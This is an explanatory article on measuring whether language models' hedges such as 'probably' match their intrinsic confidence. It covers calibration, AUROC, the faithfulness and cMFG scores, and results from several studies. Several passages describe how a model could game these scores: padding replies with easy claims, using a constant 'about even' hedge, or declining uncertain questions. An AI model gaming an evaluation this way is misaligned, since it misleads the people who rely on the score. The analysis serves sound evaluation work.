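# How to test whether a language model's hedging is faithful

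## What a hedge can be faithful to

A language model can give the same answer with different degrees of certainty. If a user asks who wrote the screenplay of the film *The Dress*, a model might reply "Harold Pinter wrote it", "Harold Pinter probably wrote it", or "I'm not sure, but I think it was Harold Pinter". "Probably" and "I'm not sure, but I think" are hedges, words or phrases that lower the certainty of an answer. Papers on the subject also call them epistemic markers. The model might instead reply "I don't know", which is an abstention because it gives no answer.

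The question comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), in which a model given a plain instruction named Pinter without qualification. When instructed to convey uncertainty and given a few examples, it replied that the writer was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam, the film's Dutch director. Only the hedged answer was correct. A single case proves little, but it shows why someone might test whether a model's "probably" carries any information.

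Linguists use "hedge" more widely than most tests on language models do. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) uses the term for approximators such as "about" and "somewhat", which make a claim less precise, and on some accounts also for plausibility shields such as "I think", which weaken the speaker's commitment to the claim. Tests on language models mostly concern shields, because trivia questions with a single right name or date leave little to approximate.

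### Three things to check against

A tester can compare "probably" with how strongly the model favors the answer "Pinter", with the facts about the screenplay, or with what the word leads people to believe and do.

A tester can see the model's preference by asking the same question many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that strongly favours Pinter will name Pinter nearly every time, while a model with no firm answer will name several different writers. Researchers call the strength of this preference intrinsic confidence and put it on a scale from 0 to 1. They use the same scale for the wording's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give to the answer being true, judging by the wording alone. A hedge is faithful when the two numbers match, whether or not the answer is true. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) explain in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust;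 Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a reader could then take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well contradict itself.

Checking a hedge against the facts requires an answer key. If a model says it is "90% sure" of each of a hundred answers, about ninety should be right. This match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers is called factual calibration.

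The remaining check uses readers' forecasts. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's text as calibrated if it leads its readers to make calibrated forecasts. Its example is a doctor who reads a clinical note written by a model and later has to diagnose the patient. Across all the cases where the doctor puts 40% on a diagnosis, that diagnosis should be right 40% of the time. This definition ties calibration to a particular reader, so the same note could be calibrated for a specialist but not for the patient's family. A reader's belief also differs from their reliance, which is whether they act on the answer.

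These checks can give different results for the same reply. Suppose the model names Pinter in all twenty repetitions and states the answer flatly. Its wording matches its intrinsic confidence, so the reply is faithful. But the answer is false and will mislead anyone who believes it. Yona and colleagues called such cases "honest mistakes" in their 2026 paper, since no change of wording could fix them without misreporting the model's confidence. The 2024 paper makes the same point with a model that has learned from conspiracy channels and is highly confident in a falsehood. A hedge that matched the low chance of the claim being true would misrepresent the model's confidence in it.

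A correct answer can also be worded unfaithfully. A model whose repeated answers split evenly between Pinter and van Warmerdam might give van Warmerdam, the correct answer, without hedging. That wording is unfaithful because the next run could have given Pinter in the same tone.

Models give confident wrong answers often enough to matter. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such answers in seven open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first picked out trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then placed each question in a slightly different setting, for example after a message in the voice of a child with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now got it wrong. To decide which errors counted as certain, they measured the model's certainty (for instance, the probability it assigned to the first word-piece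 of its answer) and chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version, between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the cut-off, and the results for the Llama and Gemma models were similar. These percentages cover only facts that the models got right in another setting. They exclude cases like the Pinter one, where a model may have stored the wrong name, so they don't measure how common confident errors are overall.

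If a model's intrinsic confidence is calibrated, so that the answers it repeats 70% of the time are right 70% of the time, then faithful hedges will be factually calibrated too. Measuring how closely a model meets this condition takes some simple statistics.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a reader decide whether to believe a particular answer. In the standard example, which Yona and colleagues use in the 2026 paper, a model gives a confidence of 0.6 every time and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but a reader with ten of its answers can't tell which ones to believe. The model lacks discrimination, the tendency of right answers to carry higher confidence than wrong ones.

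Three invented models make the difference concrete. Each answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Model | Confidence it states | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| C | 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

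Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures only calibration. The tester groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Models A and B have no gaps. Model C has a gap of 5 points on its six right answers and 85 points on its four wrong ones, so its ECE is 37 points, or 0.37. Some papers group answers by equal ranges of confidence and others into groups of equal size, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

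AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For model B, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, which gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71. Model A's pairs all tie, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. Model C scores a perfect 1 despite its bad calibration. Ties matter a lot for hedges, because a model that writes "I think" before every answer expresses the same confidence in all of them.

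The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Model A scores 0.16 on each right answer and 0.36 on each wrong one, which averages to 0.24. Saying "50%" every time always scores 0.25. Neither model A nor model B has any calibration error, so model B's better score comes entirely from discrimination.

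Poor discrimination is harder to repair than poor calibration. Someone who learned that model C's "85%" means "wrong" could tell exactly which of its answers were right. Model A gives 60% for every answer, so no relabelling can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Real models can come close to model A. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, twelve models of the GPT-4o generation and earlier stated an average confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence of 69.7% was fairly close to its accuracy of 74%, but it was only about 3 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Other ways of extracting confidence do better. Yona and colleagues' 2026 review of published results on factual questions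 puts most AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85, about model B's level or somewhat above. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports that discrimination was weak for every method it compared in languages with fewer resources, which made even good calibration less useful there.

The same statistics apply to people's judgments. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants answers with the models' ordinary explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the judgments of participants, who saw only the text, scored 0.59 to 0.60. Much of the information in the models' probabilities did not reach the participants, and well-placed hedges are supposed to convey it.

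### Where the tests came from

The earliest of the founding studies, *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020; formally published 2022), already dealt with ordinary words. The researchers asked BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, trivia questions and labelled its replies for correctness and for whether the wording admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or sounded confident. The bot sounded confident on 29.45% of the questions, but only 14% of those confident answers were right. A separate predictor trained on the chatbot's internal representations could estimate fairly well which answers were correct, so the model contained useful information about correctness that its wording didn't show. The researchers used the predictor's estimates to make the bot rephrase each answer with a fitting degree of doubt.

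In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its own confidence. After an arithmetic answer such as "897", the model would add "61%" or "medium". They trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with GPT-3's success rate on problems of that type, then tested it on different material. On questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, its Brier score was 0.220, better than the 0.341 for a constant guess carried over from training. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess (0.153) and worse than GPT-3's raw token probabilities without any training (0.104). Lin and colleagues also tested superficial cues such as the size of the numbers and found that these did not account for the result. Such cues were a possible explanation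 because the labels described types of problem, so the model could have learned only that some sums look hard.

Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied how much a model's own probabilities reveal about what it knows. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when it saw lettered options and picked a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. For open questions they introduced two measures that later papers still use. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it judges an answer it has proposed. P(IK), for "I know", is an estimate from the question alone of whether the model will answer correctly, and it requires extra training. P(IK) carried over in part from trivia to mathematics and code,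 but it was poorly calibrated there. The good results therefore hold under fairly specific conditions, and none of these measures involves the words that a user would read.

Zhou and colleagues put the hedges into the prompt. They appended fifty different expressions to trivia questions, so that the model had to continue from "I think it's..." or "I'm certain it's...", and counted the correct completions. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after weakening expressions and 40% after strengthening ones. In one set of questions, "I'm certain it's" gave 42% accuracy and "I would need to double check but maybe it's" gave 56%. Zhou and colleagues found a possible reason in a popular training dataset, where expressions of uncertainty tend to occur in the answers on question-and-answer websites and expressions of certainty in the questions. They suggest that models may be imitating how people use such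 phrases. The experiment gives grounds for doubting that "I think" in a model's output reports anything about the model, although it does not test hedges that a model produces by itself.

Later work moved from stated percentages towards phrases that people use in conversation. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites psychological research in which people find verbal expressions more natural and numbers less ambiguous. In its own comparison, models trained to give numbers were only slightly more faithful than models trained to hedge in words, so words do not seem much harder to learn. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a worded hedge can either report an estimate produced by another method, as in Mielke and colleagues' rephrased answers, or be the estimate itself, as in Lin and colleagues' "medium". If a hedge that reports another method's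 estimate turns out wrong, the fault may lie in the estimate rather than in the wording.

Training models to choose good hedges is still an unsolved problem. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the confidence behind a given phrase still varied from one set of questions to another.

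Hedges in words are also harder to score than hedges like "61%", because a word like "probably" has no fixed numerical value. Mielke and colleagues largely avoided this problem by sorting answers into confident and not confident, which puts "I'm almost sure" in the same category as "I have no idea". The decisiveness scale in Yona and colleagues' 2024 paper gives those two phrases very different values, so a hedge can be compared directly with the model's intrinsic confidence.

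## Scoring hedges against the model's own repeated answers

The method that Yona and colleagues proposed in 2024 scores how well a hedge matches the model's intrinsic confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester needs only the model's reply, a batch of further replies to the same question, and a judge model (a language model that scores the other model's text), with no answer key. Most later studies of faithfulness use this score or a modified version.

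### Scoring a single reply

The judge model first splits the reply into assertions. In an example from the 2024 paper, a model makes two assertions, that Barack Obama is an American politician and that he was born in 1961, and hedges only the second, with "I think" and "I'm not sure".

The judge then gives each assertion a decisiveness score. For an assertion A in a reply R to a question Q, the definition is:

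dec(A) = Pr(A is true | R, Q)

The judge must rely only on the question and the reply, not on anything it knows about the subject. Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge and showed it a few scored examples. In one example, the question is in which episode of the television series *Criminal Minds* a character becomes a profiler. An answer that begins with "I think" gets 0.8. An answer that names "either the first or second episode" is split into two assertions, each scored 0.5, so the judge can register uncertainty even without a hedge word. The judge's scores generally agreed with a survey of how people read such phrases, but Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, later found much weaker agreement using the same set-up.

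To estimate intrinsic confidence, the tester asks the model the same question 20 more times. The reply under test comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word-piece, while the further answers involve random choice. The judge counts how many of them contradict the original assertion:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of further answers that contradict A) / 20

The text of the 2024 paper describes confidence as the fraction of answers that contradict A, but the formula subtracts that fraction from one.

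Counting contradictions is more lenient than counting matches. If a model asked where Obama was born sometimes answers "Honolulu, Hawaii" and sometimes just "Hawaii", the answers don't contradict each other, so its confidence stays high. An earlier method grouped answers only if each implied the other, so it would have treated these as different answers. Yona and colleagues chose the lenient rule because models often add details in one answer and leave them out in the next. The rule also gives vague assertions higher confidence than precise ones, since fewer answers can contradict "in the 1960s" than "in 1961".

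The rule can also assign full confidence to a model that usually declines to answer, because the judge is instructed that an answer which avoids the question contradicts nothing. Suppose a model names a director, and then 15 of the 20 further answers say "I don't know" while 5 name the same director. The formula gives a confidence of 1.0. Liu and colleagues changed this step in *MetaFaith*. Their judge decides whether each further reply, taken as a whole, supports the assertion, and a verdict of "not applicable" counts as half a contradiction. If the judge gave that verdict to all 15 refusals, the confidence would drop to 0.625. Their version also works for longer replies, whereas the 2024 procedure assumes that every reply contains the same number of assertions in the same order.

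The last step compares the two scores. For a reply with n assertions:

faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

The sum runs over all the assertions in the reply. Because the formula uses the absolute gap, it penalizes a needless hedge as much as a missing one of the same size.

### A worked example

This example returns to the question about the screenwriter of *The Dress* and uses invented counts. The model replies, "*The Dress* is a Dutch film. I think Harold Pinter wrote it."

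The assertion that the film is Dutch has no hedge, so its decisiveness is 1.0. Its confidence is also 1.0, even if none of the 20 further answers mentions the Netherlands, because none of them contradicts the assertion. The gap is therefore 0.

The words "I think" give the assertion about Pinter a decisiveness of 0.8. Of the 20 further answers, 9 name Pinter, 8 name Alex van Warmerdam and 3 name other people. Eleven answers contradict the assertion, so its confidence is 1 − 11/20 = 0.45, and the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.35. The reply's other assertion has a gap of 0, so the whole reply scores 1 − (0 + 0.35)/2 = 0.825.

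The easy fact about the Netherlands accounts for much of that score. If the reply had contained only the assertion about Pinter, it would have scored 0.65. A model could therefore raise its score by padding its replies with high-confidence claims, which is one reason to prefer questions with one-line answers.

If the answer contained only the Pinter assertion, a flat "Harold Pinter wrote it" would score 0.45, and "the odds are about even that Harold Pinter wrote it" would score 0.95. The score doesn't depend on who actually wrote the work. If all 20 further answers had named Pinter, the flat statement would score 1.0 even though it is false, and adding "I think" would lower the score to 0.8.

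Twenty answers give a fairly rough estimate of a model's confidence. A model that names Pinter half the time will often name him 8 or 12 times out of 20 by chance, which moves its measured confidence by 0.1. Because of this noise, even a model whose wording always matched its true confidence would score about 0.93 on average if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues kept the number at 20 in *MetaFaith* because earlier work had found little benefit from drawing more.

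### From single replies to a whole model

The simplest way to score a model is to average the faithfulness of all its replies. Yona and colleagues call this average mean faithful generation, or MFG. For N questions:

MFG = (1/N) × Σ faithfulness(R)

MFG depends heavily on how confident the model is. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1 and its MFG equals its average confidence, so a model with an average confidence of 0.8 would get an MFG of 0.8 without expressing any uncertainty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism, that a uniformly decisive model can score well if it is highly confident in most of its answers.

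Conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, is meant to remove this advantage. It is the average faithfulness that a model would have if every level of confidence were equally common:

cMFG = average over v of E(faithfulness | conf = v), with v uniform between 0 and 1

The tester sorts the replies into ten bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), finds the average faithfulness in each bin, and then averages those ten numbers. A bin with 5 replies therefore counts as much as a bin with 500. The model that never hedges now scores about 0.5, because its unhedged wording is as inaccurate in the low bins as it is accurate in the high ones.

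Because the low bins get equal weight, the score also rewards some odd wording. To score full marks on an answer with a confidence of 0.1, a model has to phrase it so that readers give it a 10% chance of being true. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* reports an experiment that trained models on this mapping. One of them produced replies that give an answer and deny it in the same sentence, such as "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and works, more than half of that model's hedges were "impossible" or "almost impossible".

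The choice to score the greedy reply seems to matter little. In the same paper, this model's cMFG was 0.76 for randomly sampled replies and 0.78 for greedy ones. Cost matters more, since evaluating one model on one set of roughly 1,000 questions cost about $25 with GPT-5 as the judge.

### What the 2024 models scored

Yona and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemini (Nano, Pro and Ultra), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on 932 questions from PopQA and 932 from Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. They tried to remove ambiguous questions, because a model's answers may vary when a question can be read in different ways as well as when the model lacks knowledge. For PopQA they had to rely on rules of thumb, and some ambiguous questions got through. For example, when asked who produced *Right Now*, a model replied that several songs and projects have that title.

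Each model answered under four prompts. The standard prompt asked for a short, full answer. The second told the model to give a less specific answer if it was unsure of the details. The third told it to hedge if it was uncertain, and the fourth added four example answers to that instruction, two confident and two hedged.

| Prompt | cMFG on PopQA | cMFG on Natural Questions | Questions declined |
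|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 | 1% |
| Less specific if unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 | 3% |
| Hedge if uncertain | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 | 10% |
| Hedge if uncertain, with examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 | 8% |

With the standard prompt, none of the models hedged, although the highest average confidence on PopQA was only about 0.8. Their scores are close to what the formula gives any model that never hedges. With 20 further answers, confidence can only be a multiple of 0.05, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.52 rather than 0.50 if each bin includes its upper limit.

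Asking for hedges helped some models on some questions. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included examples. GPT-4 Turbo improved from 0.58 to 0.63 with the examples. Gemini Nano stayed between 0.51 and 0.54 under every prompt. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt and found only a weak correlation. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and did not hedge some that they kept changing.

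The prompt with examples also changed the answers. The paper lists ten randomly chosen questions that a model answered without hedging under the standard prompt and, according to the authors, with hedging under the prompt with examples. In four of them, the new reply named a different person or radio station. Two of the "hedged" replies only added "As of my last update", which relates more to the date of the information than to whether the model would give the same answer again. A change in cMFG between prompts can therefore come from different answers as well as different wording.

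These models are now old, but scores have not risen much for models without special training. Yona and colleagues (2026) put current models at 0.5 to 0.7. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues told models to hedge when uncertain, but the average cMFG across ten sets of questions was still 0.51 for GPT-5, 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash.

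### What a constant hedge scores

To interpret a score like 0.6, a reader needs to know what a model could score if its hedging didn't depend on its confidence. That baseline follows from the formula, assuming that replies are spread evenly across the bins.

Suppose a model words every answer with the same decisiveness d. A share d of the confidence scale lies below d, where the average gap is d/2. The remaining share, 1 − d, lies above it, where the average gap is (1 − d)/2. The model's score is therefore:

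cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

A model that always sounds certain has d = 1 and scores 0.5. A model that says "the odds are about even" before every answer has d = 0.5 and scores 0.75, because it can never be off by more than 0.5. That is higher than all 40 results in the 2024 study and the averages for GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models. Milder hedges also score well. "I think" has a decisiveness of 0.8 in the judge's example, so a model that said it before every answer would score 0.66, higher than every 2024 result except Gemini Ultra's 0.70. A model that said "probably" before every answer, at a decisiveness of 0.69, would score 0.71, higher than all the 2024 results.

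None of these constant hedges tells the reader which answers to doubt. In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues object to factual calibration partly because a model that can't tell its true answers from its false ones would have to hedge them all equally. They repeat in their 2026 paper that a model which hedges uniformly "provides no signal". Both comments are about calibration, but cMFG has the same weakness.

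The 2024 paper calls 0.5 the baseline on the grounds that a model would score 0.5 if it ignored its confidence and either always answered decisively or answered at a random level of decisiveness. This is correct for always answering decisively, but it holds for random decisiveness only if the model picks at random between the two ends of the scale, total certainty and total denial. If decisiveness is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between it and an independent, evenly spread confidence is one third, so the score is about 0.67. Strategies that ignore confidence can score anything from 0.5 to 0.75.

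Later papers describe the 0.5 baseline more broadly. The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues equates 0.5 with decisiveness that is independent of confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues extend it to any "random or constant" expressed confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* correctly calls 0.5 the worst case for wording uncorrelated with confidence, but wrongly says that a model whose wording runs opposite to its confidence would score 0. A model whose decisiveness always equaled one minus its confidence would score 0.5, the same as one that never hedged. Even the worst strategy, which is to sound certain when confidence is below one half and deny the answer when it is above, would score about 0.25.

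| How the model words its answers | cMFG | Rank correlation with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness always equals confidence | 1.00 | 1 |
| Always "about even" (0.5) | 0.75 | undefined |
| Always "probably" (0.69) | 0.71 | undefined |
| Random, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Always "I think" (0.8) | 0.66 | undefined |
| Rises with confidence, but only from 0.8 to 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Always certain (1.0) | 0.50 | undefined |
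| Exactly opposite to confidence | 0.50 | −1 |

The last column shows what cMFG misses. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same answers, one by decisiveness and one by confidence. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If every answer has the same hedge, decisiveness can't be used to order them, so the correlation can't be calculated.

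The model whose decisiveness rises from 0.8 to 1 says something like "I think" when its answers vary widely and sounds certain when they are stable, so a reader who knew its habits could rank its answers perfectly by stability. But its cMFG is only 0.60, well below that of a model that says "about even" every time. Rank correlation ignores the level of certainty, so it would give this model a perfect score even though its wording makes weak guesses sound 80% certain. A study needs to report both numbers to show whether the hedges separate stable answers from unstable ones and whether they convey the right level of certainty. It should also report how many answers had no hedge, because when only a few answers out of hundreds are hedged, there are few differences in decisiveness to rank.

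Liu and Cohan keep these two questions apart, though they measure something slightly different. They calculate a model's average confidence when it uses each hedge phrase. They then report how far its confidence in individual answers departs from that average and, separately, whether the phrases keep the same order from one set of questions to another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation between orderings was 0.86. It fell to 0.39 when they left out answers with no hedge, so most of the apparent consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging.

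The 0.75 mark also helps judge attempts to train better hedging. The fine-tuned models in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* had cMFG scores between 0.59 and 0.81. Those above 0.75 did better than any constant hedge could, but the scores of the others don't show whether their hedges tracked confidence.

### Empty bins and a revised score

The published criticisms of cMFG concern a related fault. Some models rarely or never have low confidence, so several of the ten bins contain few replies or none. The tester must assign a value to the empty bins, and Liu, Caciularu and colleagues describe the effect of using 0.5. In their example, a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1, and its wording matches that confidence perfectly. Only four bins contain replies, so the model scores (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.70 instead of 1.

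They and Gani and colleagues, whose author lists overlap, use a revised score called cMFG*. It sorts the replies by confidence and cuts them into groups of equal size, so no group is empty. It then weights each group's average faithfulness f by w, the width of the stretch of the confidence scale that the group covers:

cMFG* = Σ (w × f) / Σ w

The result is an average over the range of confidence that the model actually has. The perfectly faithful model in the example now scores 1. The change can be large for real models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.54 to 0.70, GPT-5 from 0.51 to 0.61 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.59 to 0.66. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the three under the old scoring, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best under the new scoring.

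However, the revision gives constant hedging a higher score. If a model's confidence is always between 0.6 and 1, it can say "I think" every time, at a decisiveness of 0.8. The average gap between its decisiveness and its confidence is then 0.1, so its cMFG* is 0.90. A model with the same confidence range that never hedged would get 0.80. More generally, a constant hedge in the middle of a range of width w scores 1 − w/4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.70 is therefore hard to judge without knowing how widely its confidence varied. A rank correlation is necessary alongside cMFG*, as it is alongside cMFG.

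### Confident errors and declined questions

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as confident, and any hedge on that answer lowers its score. Yona and colleagues accept this deliberately. They argue in the 2026 paper that a model may be unable to determine whether an internal confidence of 0.6 corresponds to the truth, but that it only has to detect the 0.6 and choose matching words. Since this requires only information inside the model, they consider faithfulness achievable in principle even where reliable knowledge of the facts is not. A model can therefore have a high cMFG and still confidently state errors it has learned thoroughly.

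Yona and colleagues calculated cMFG only on the questions that a model attempted, because a reply that gives no answer contains no assertion to score. This made little difference with the standard prompt, when the models declined about 1% of questions. When asked to hedge, they declined about 10%, or some 90 of the 932 questions in each set. The two prompts were therefore scored on somewhat different questions, and the excluded ones may well have been those where the models were least sure.

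A model could also exploit the exclusion by declining every question on which its answers varied and answering the rest without hedging. Its remaining replies would all be faithful, and its cMFG* score would be close to 1 however many questions it declined. Its cMFG score would depend mostly on the value the tester filled in for the empty bins.

Anyone reusing the method has to remove refusals explicitly. The judge's instructions assign them a decisiveness of 1.0, the maximum, so "I don't know" would otherwise count as fully confident. The version used by Gani and colleagues also gives the maximum score to a reply that avoids the question, and one of its examples scores "not enough information" at 1.0.

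## Sixteen models tested, and attempts to raise their scores

The 2024 study covered five models and two sets of trivia questions. A year later, in *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues measured cMFG for sixteen models on ten sets of questions. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-Mini and fourteen open models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Tulu families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Besides trivia, the questions included multiple-choice science, competition mathematics and HaluEval, a task of detecting hallucinations in answers the model didn't write.

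Each model answered 1,000 questions from each set under five prompts. One contained only the task, and the other four added a request to hedge, such as an instruction to convey confidence "as a human would".

### Scores across models and tasks

The table gives each model's average cMFG over the ten sets. "Simple request" is a prompt that tells the model to hedge precisely if it is uncertain. The last column uses whichever of the five prompts scored best on each set.

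| Model | No request | Simple request | Best prompt per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
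| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| OLMo2 7B Instruct | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| OLMo2 13B Instruct | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Tulu3 8B, first training stage | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Tulu3 8B, second stage | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Tulu3 8B, final | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Tulu3 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Without a request to hedge, the models sounded almost fully certain even when their repeated answers disagreed. Asking them to hedge helped, but the scores in the last column are flattering because they use the best prompt, chosen after the scores were known. If each model has to keep one prompt throughout, the best averages run from 0.48 to 0.62. None of the 800 combinations of model, question set and prompt scored above 0.72, which is less than the 0.75 a model can get by saying "about even" every time.

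Liu and colleagues fitted a regression to the 800 scores and found that the four requests had nearly equal effects and that model size had only a slight one. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may help models follow requests for hedging, because the Tulu model improved with each stage of its training. Its scores rose only from 0.52 to 0.53 to 0.55, which is weak evidence.

They also compared each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across question sets and prompts. For fourteen of the sixteen models, the rank correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.65, although its cMFG was among the lower scores. Because these correlations compare averages, they show whether a model hedges more on the sets where it is less sure, but not whether it hedges on the answers it is less sure of within a set.

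### Scores too low for wording to explain

On HaluEval, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 under all five prompts, and GPT-4o-Mini scored either 0.00 or 0.10. Liu and colleagues do not explain these scores in the main text or the appendix.

Bad wording alone could hardly produce such low scores. If a model's replies contain one assertion each and fill all ten confidence bins, its cMFG can't fall below about 0.2, because no wording can be very far from a confidence near 0.5. A more likely cause is that empty bins counted as zero. If a model always gave the same verdict on a given question and always sounded certain, all its replies would fall in the top bin and score 1 there, but the nine empty bins would bring the average down to 0.10, which is one of GPT-4o-Mini's scores. Gemini's exact zeros need further explanation, since even one bin of well-worded replies would have raised them.

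The same problem probably affects other results. With the simple request, the final Tulu3 8B scored 0.11 on science questions and OLMo2 7B scored 0.13. Liu and colleagues interpret averages below 0.5 as worse than random wording, but a model that is confident about nearly everything and says so could also score that low. The problem also affects the rankings. Without HaluEval, Gemini's average with the best prompts would rise from 0.61 to 0.67, the highest of the sixteen.

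### Faithfulness and factual calibration

Liu and colleagues then tested whether models were more faithful where they were better calibrated to the facts. For each model, they correlated cMFG with expected calibration error and with the Brier score. They describe most of the correlations as weaker than 0.25, but only half of the 32 in their table are. All sixteen correlations with the Brier score are positive, from 0.04 to 0.66. Higher Brier scores are worse, so a model's wording tended to be somewhat more faithful where its confidence predicted correctness less well.

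These error measures compare correctness with the model's intrinsic confidence, not with the wording of its answers. The weak relationship between the two scores therefore can't tell us whether the hedges themselves were factually calibrated, but it shows that a tester can't use one score in place of the other.

A second experiment applied three methods of factual calibration to four models on four question sets. Temperature scaling adjusts one number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) estimates uncertainty from the probabilities of the word-pieces that matter most to an answer's meaning. Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) prompts the model to state relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence.

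| Method added to the simple request | cMFG |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51–0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.47–0.69 |
| SAR | 0.10–0.17 |
| FaR | 0.17–0.29 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that SAR and FaR harm faithfulness. But SAR produces a confidence estimate and doesn't rewrite the answer, so its cMFG probably fell because similar wording was compared with a different number. The choice of confidence measure can change cMFG a lot. When Liu and colleagues replaced sampling consistency with five other measures in their appendix, cMFG on PopQA ranged from 0.01 to 0.53. SAR's scores are also below 0.2, which again suggests empty bins. The experiment shows that the models' wording doesn't match SAR's estimates, but it doesn't show that SAR made the wording worse.

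### Prompts about self-monitoring

Before designing their own prompts, Liu and colleagues tried twelve existing strategies on five models and three sets of trivia-style questions. These included telling the model that it was shy, asking it to imagine itself as a light bulb that flickers when unsure, and telling it that it had recently made an overconfident mistake. The best strategies raised a model's average score by up to 0.08, but the shy personality lowered Gemini's from 0.59 to 0.55. No model averaged more than 0.66 with any strategy.

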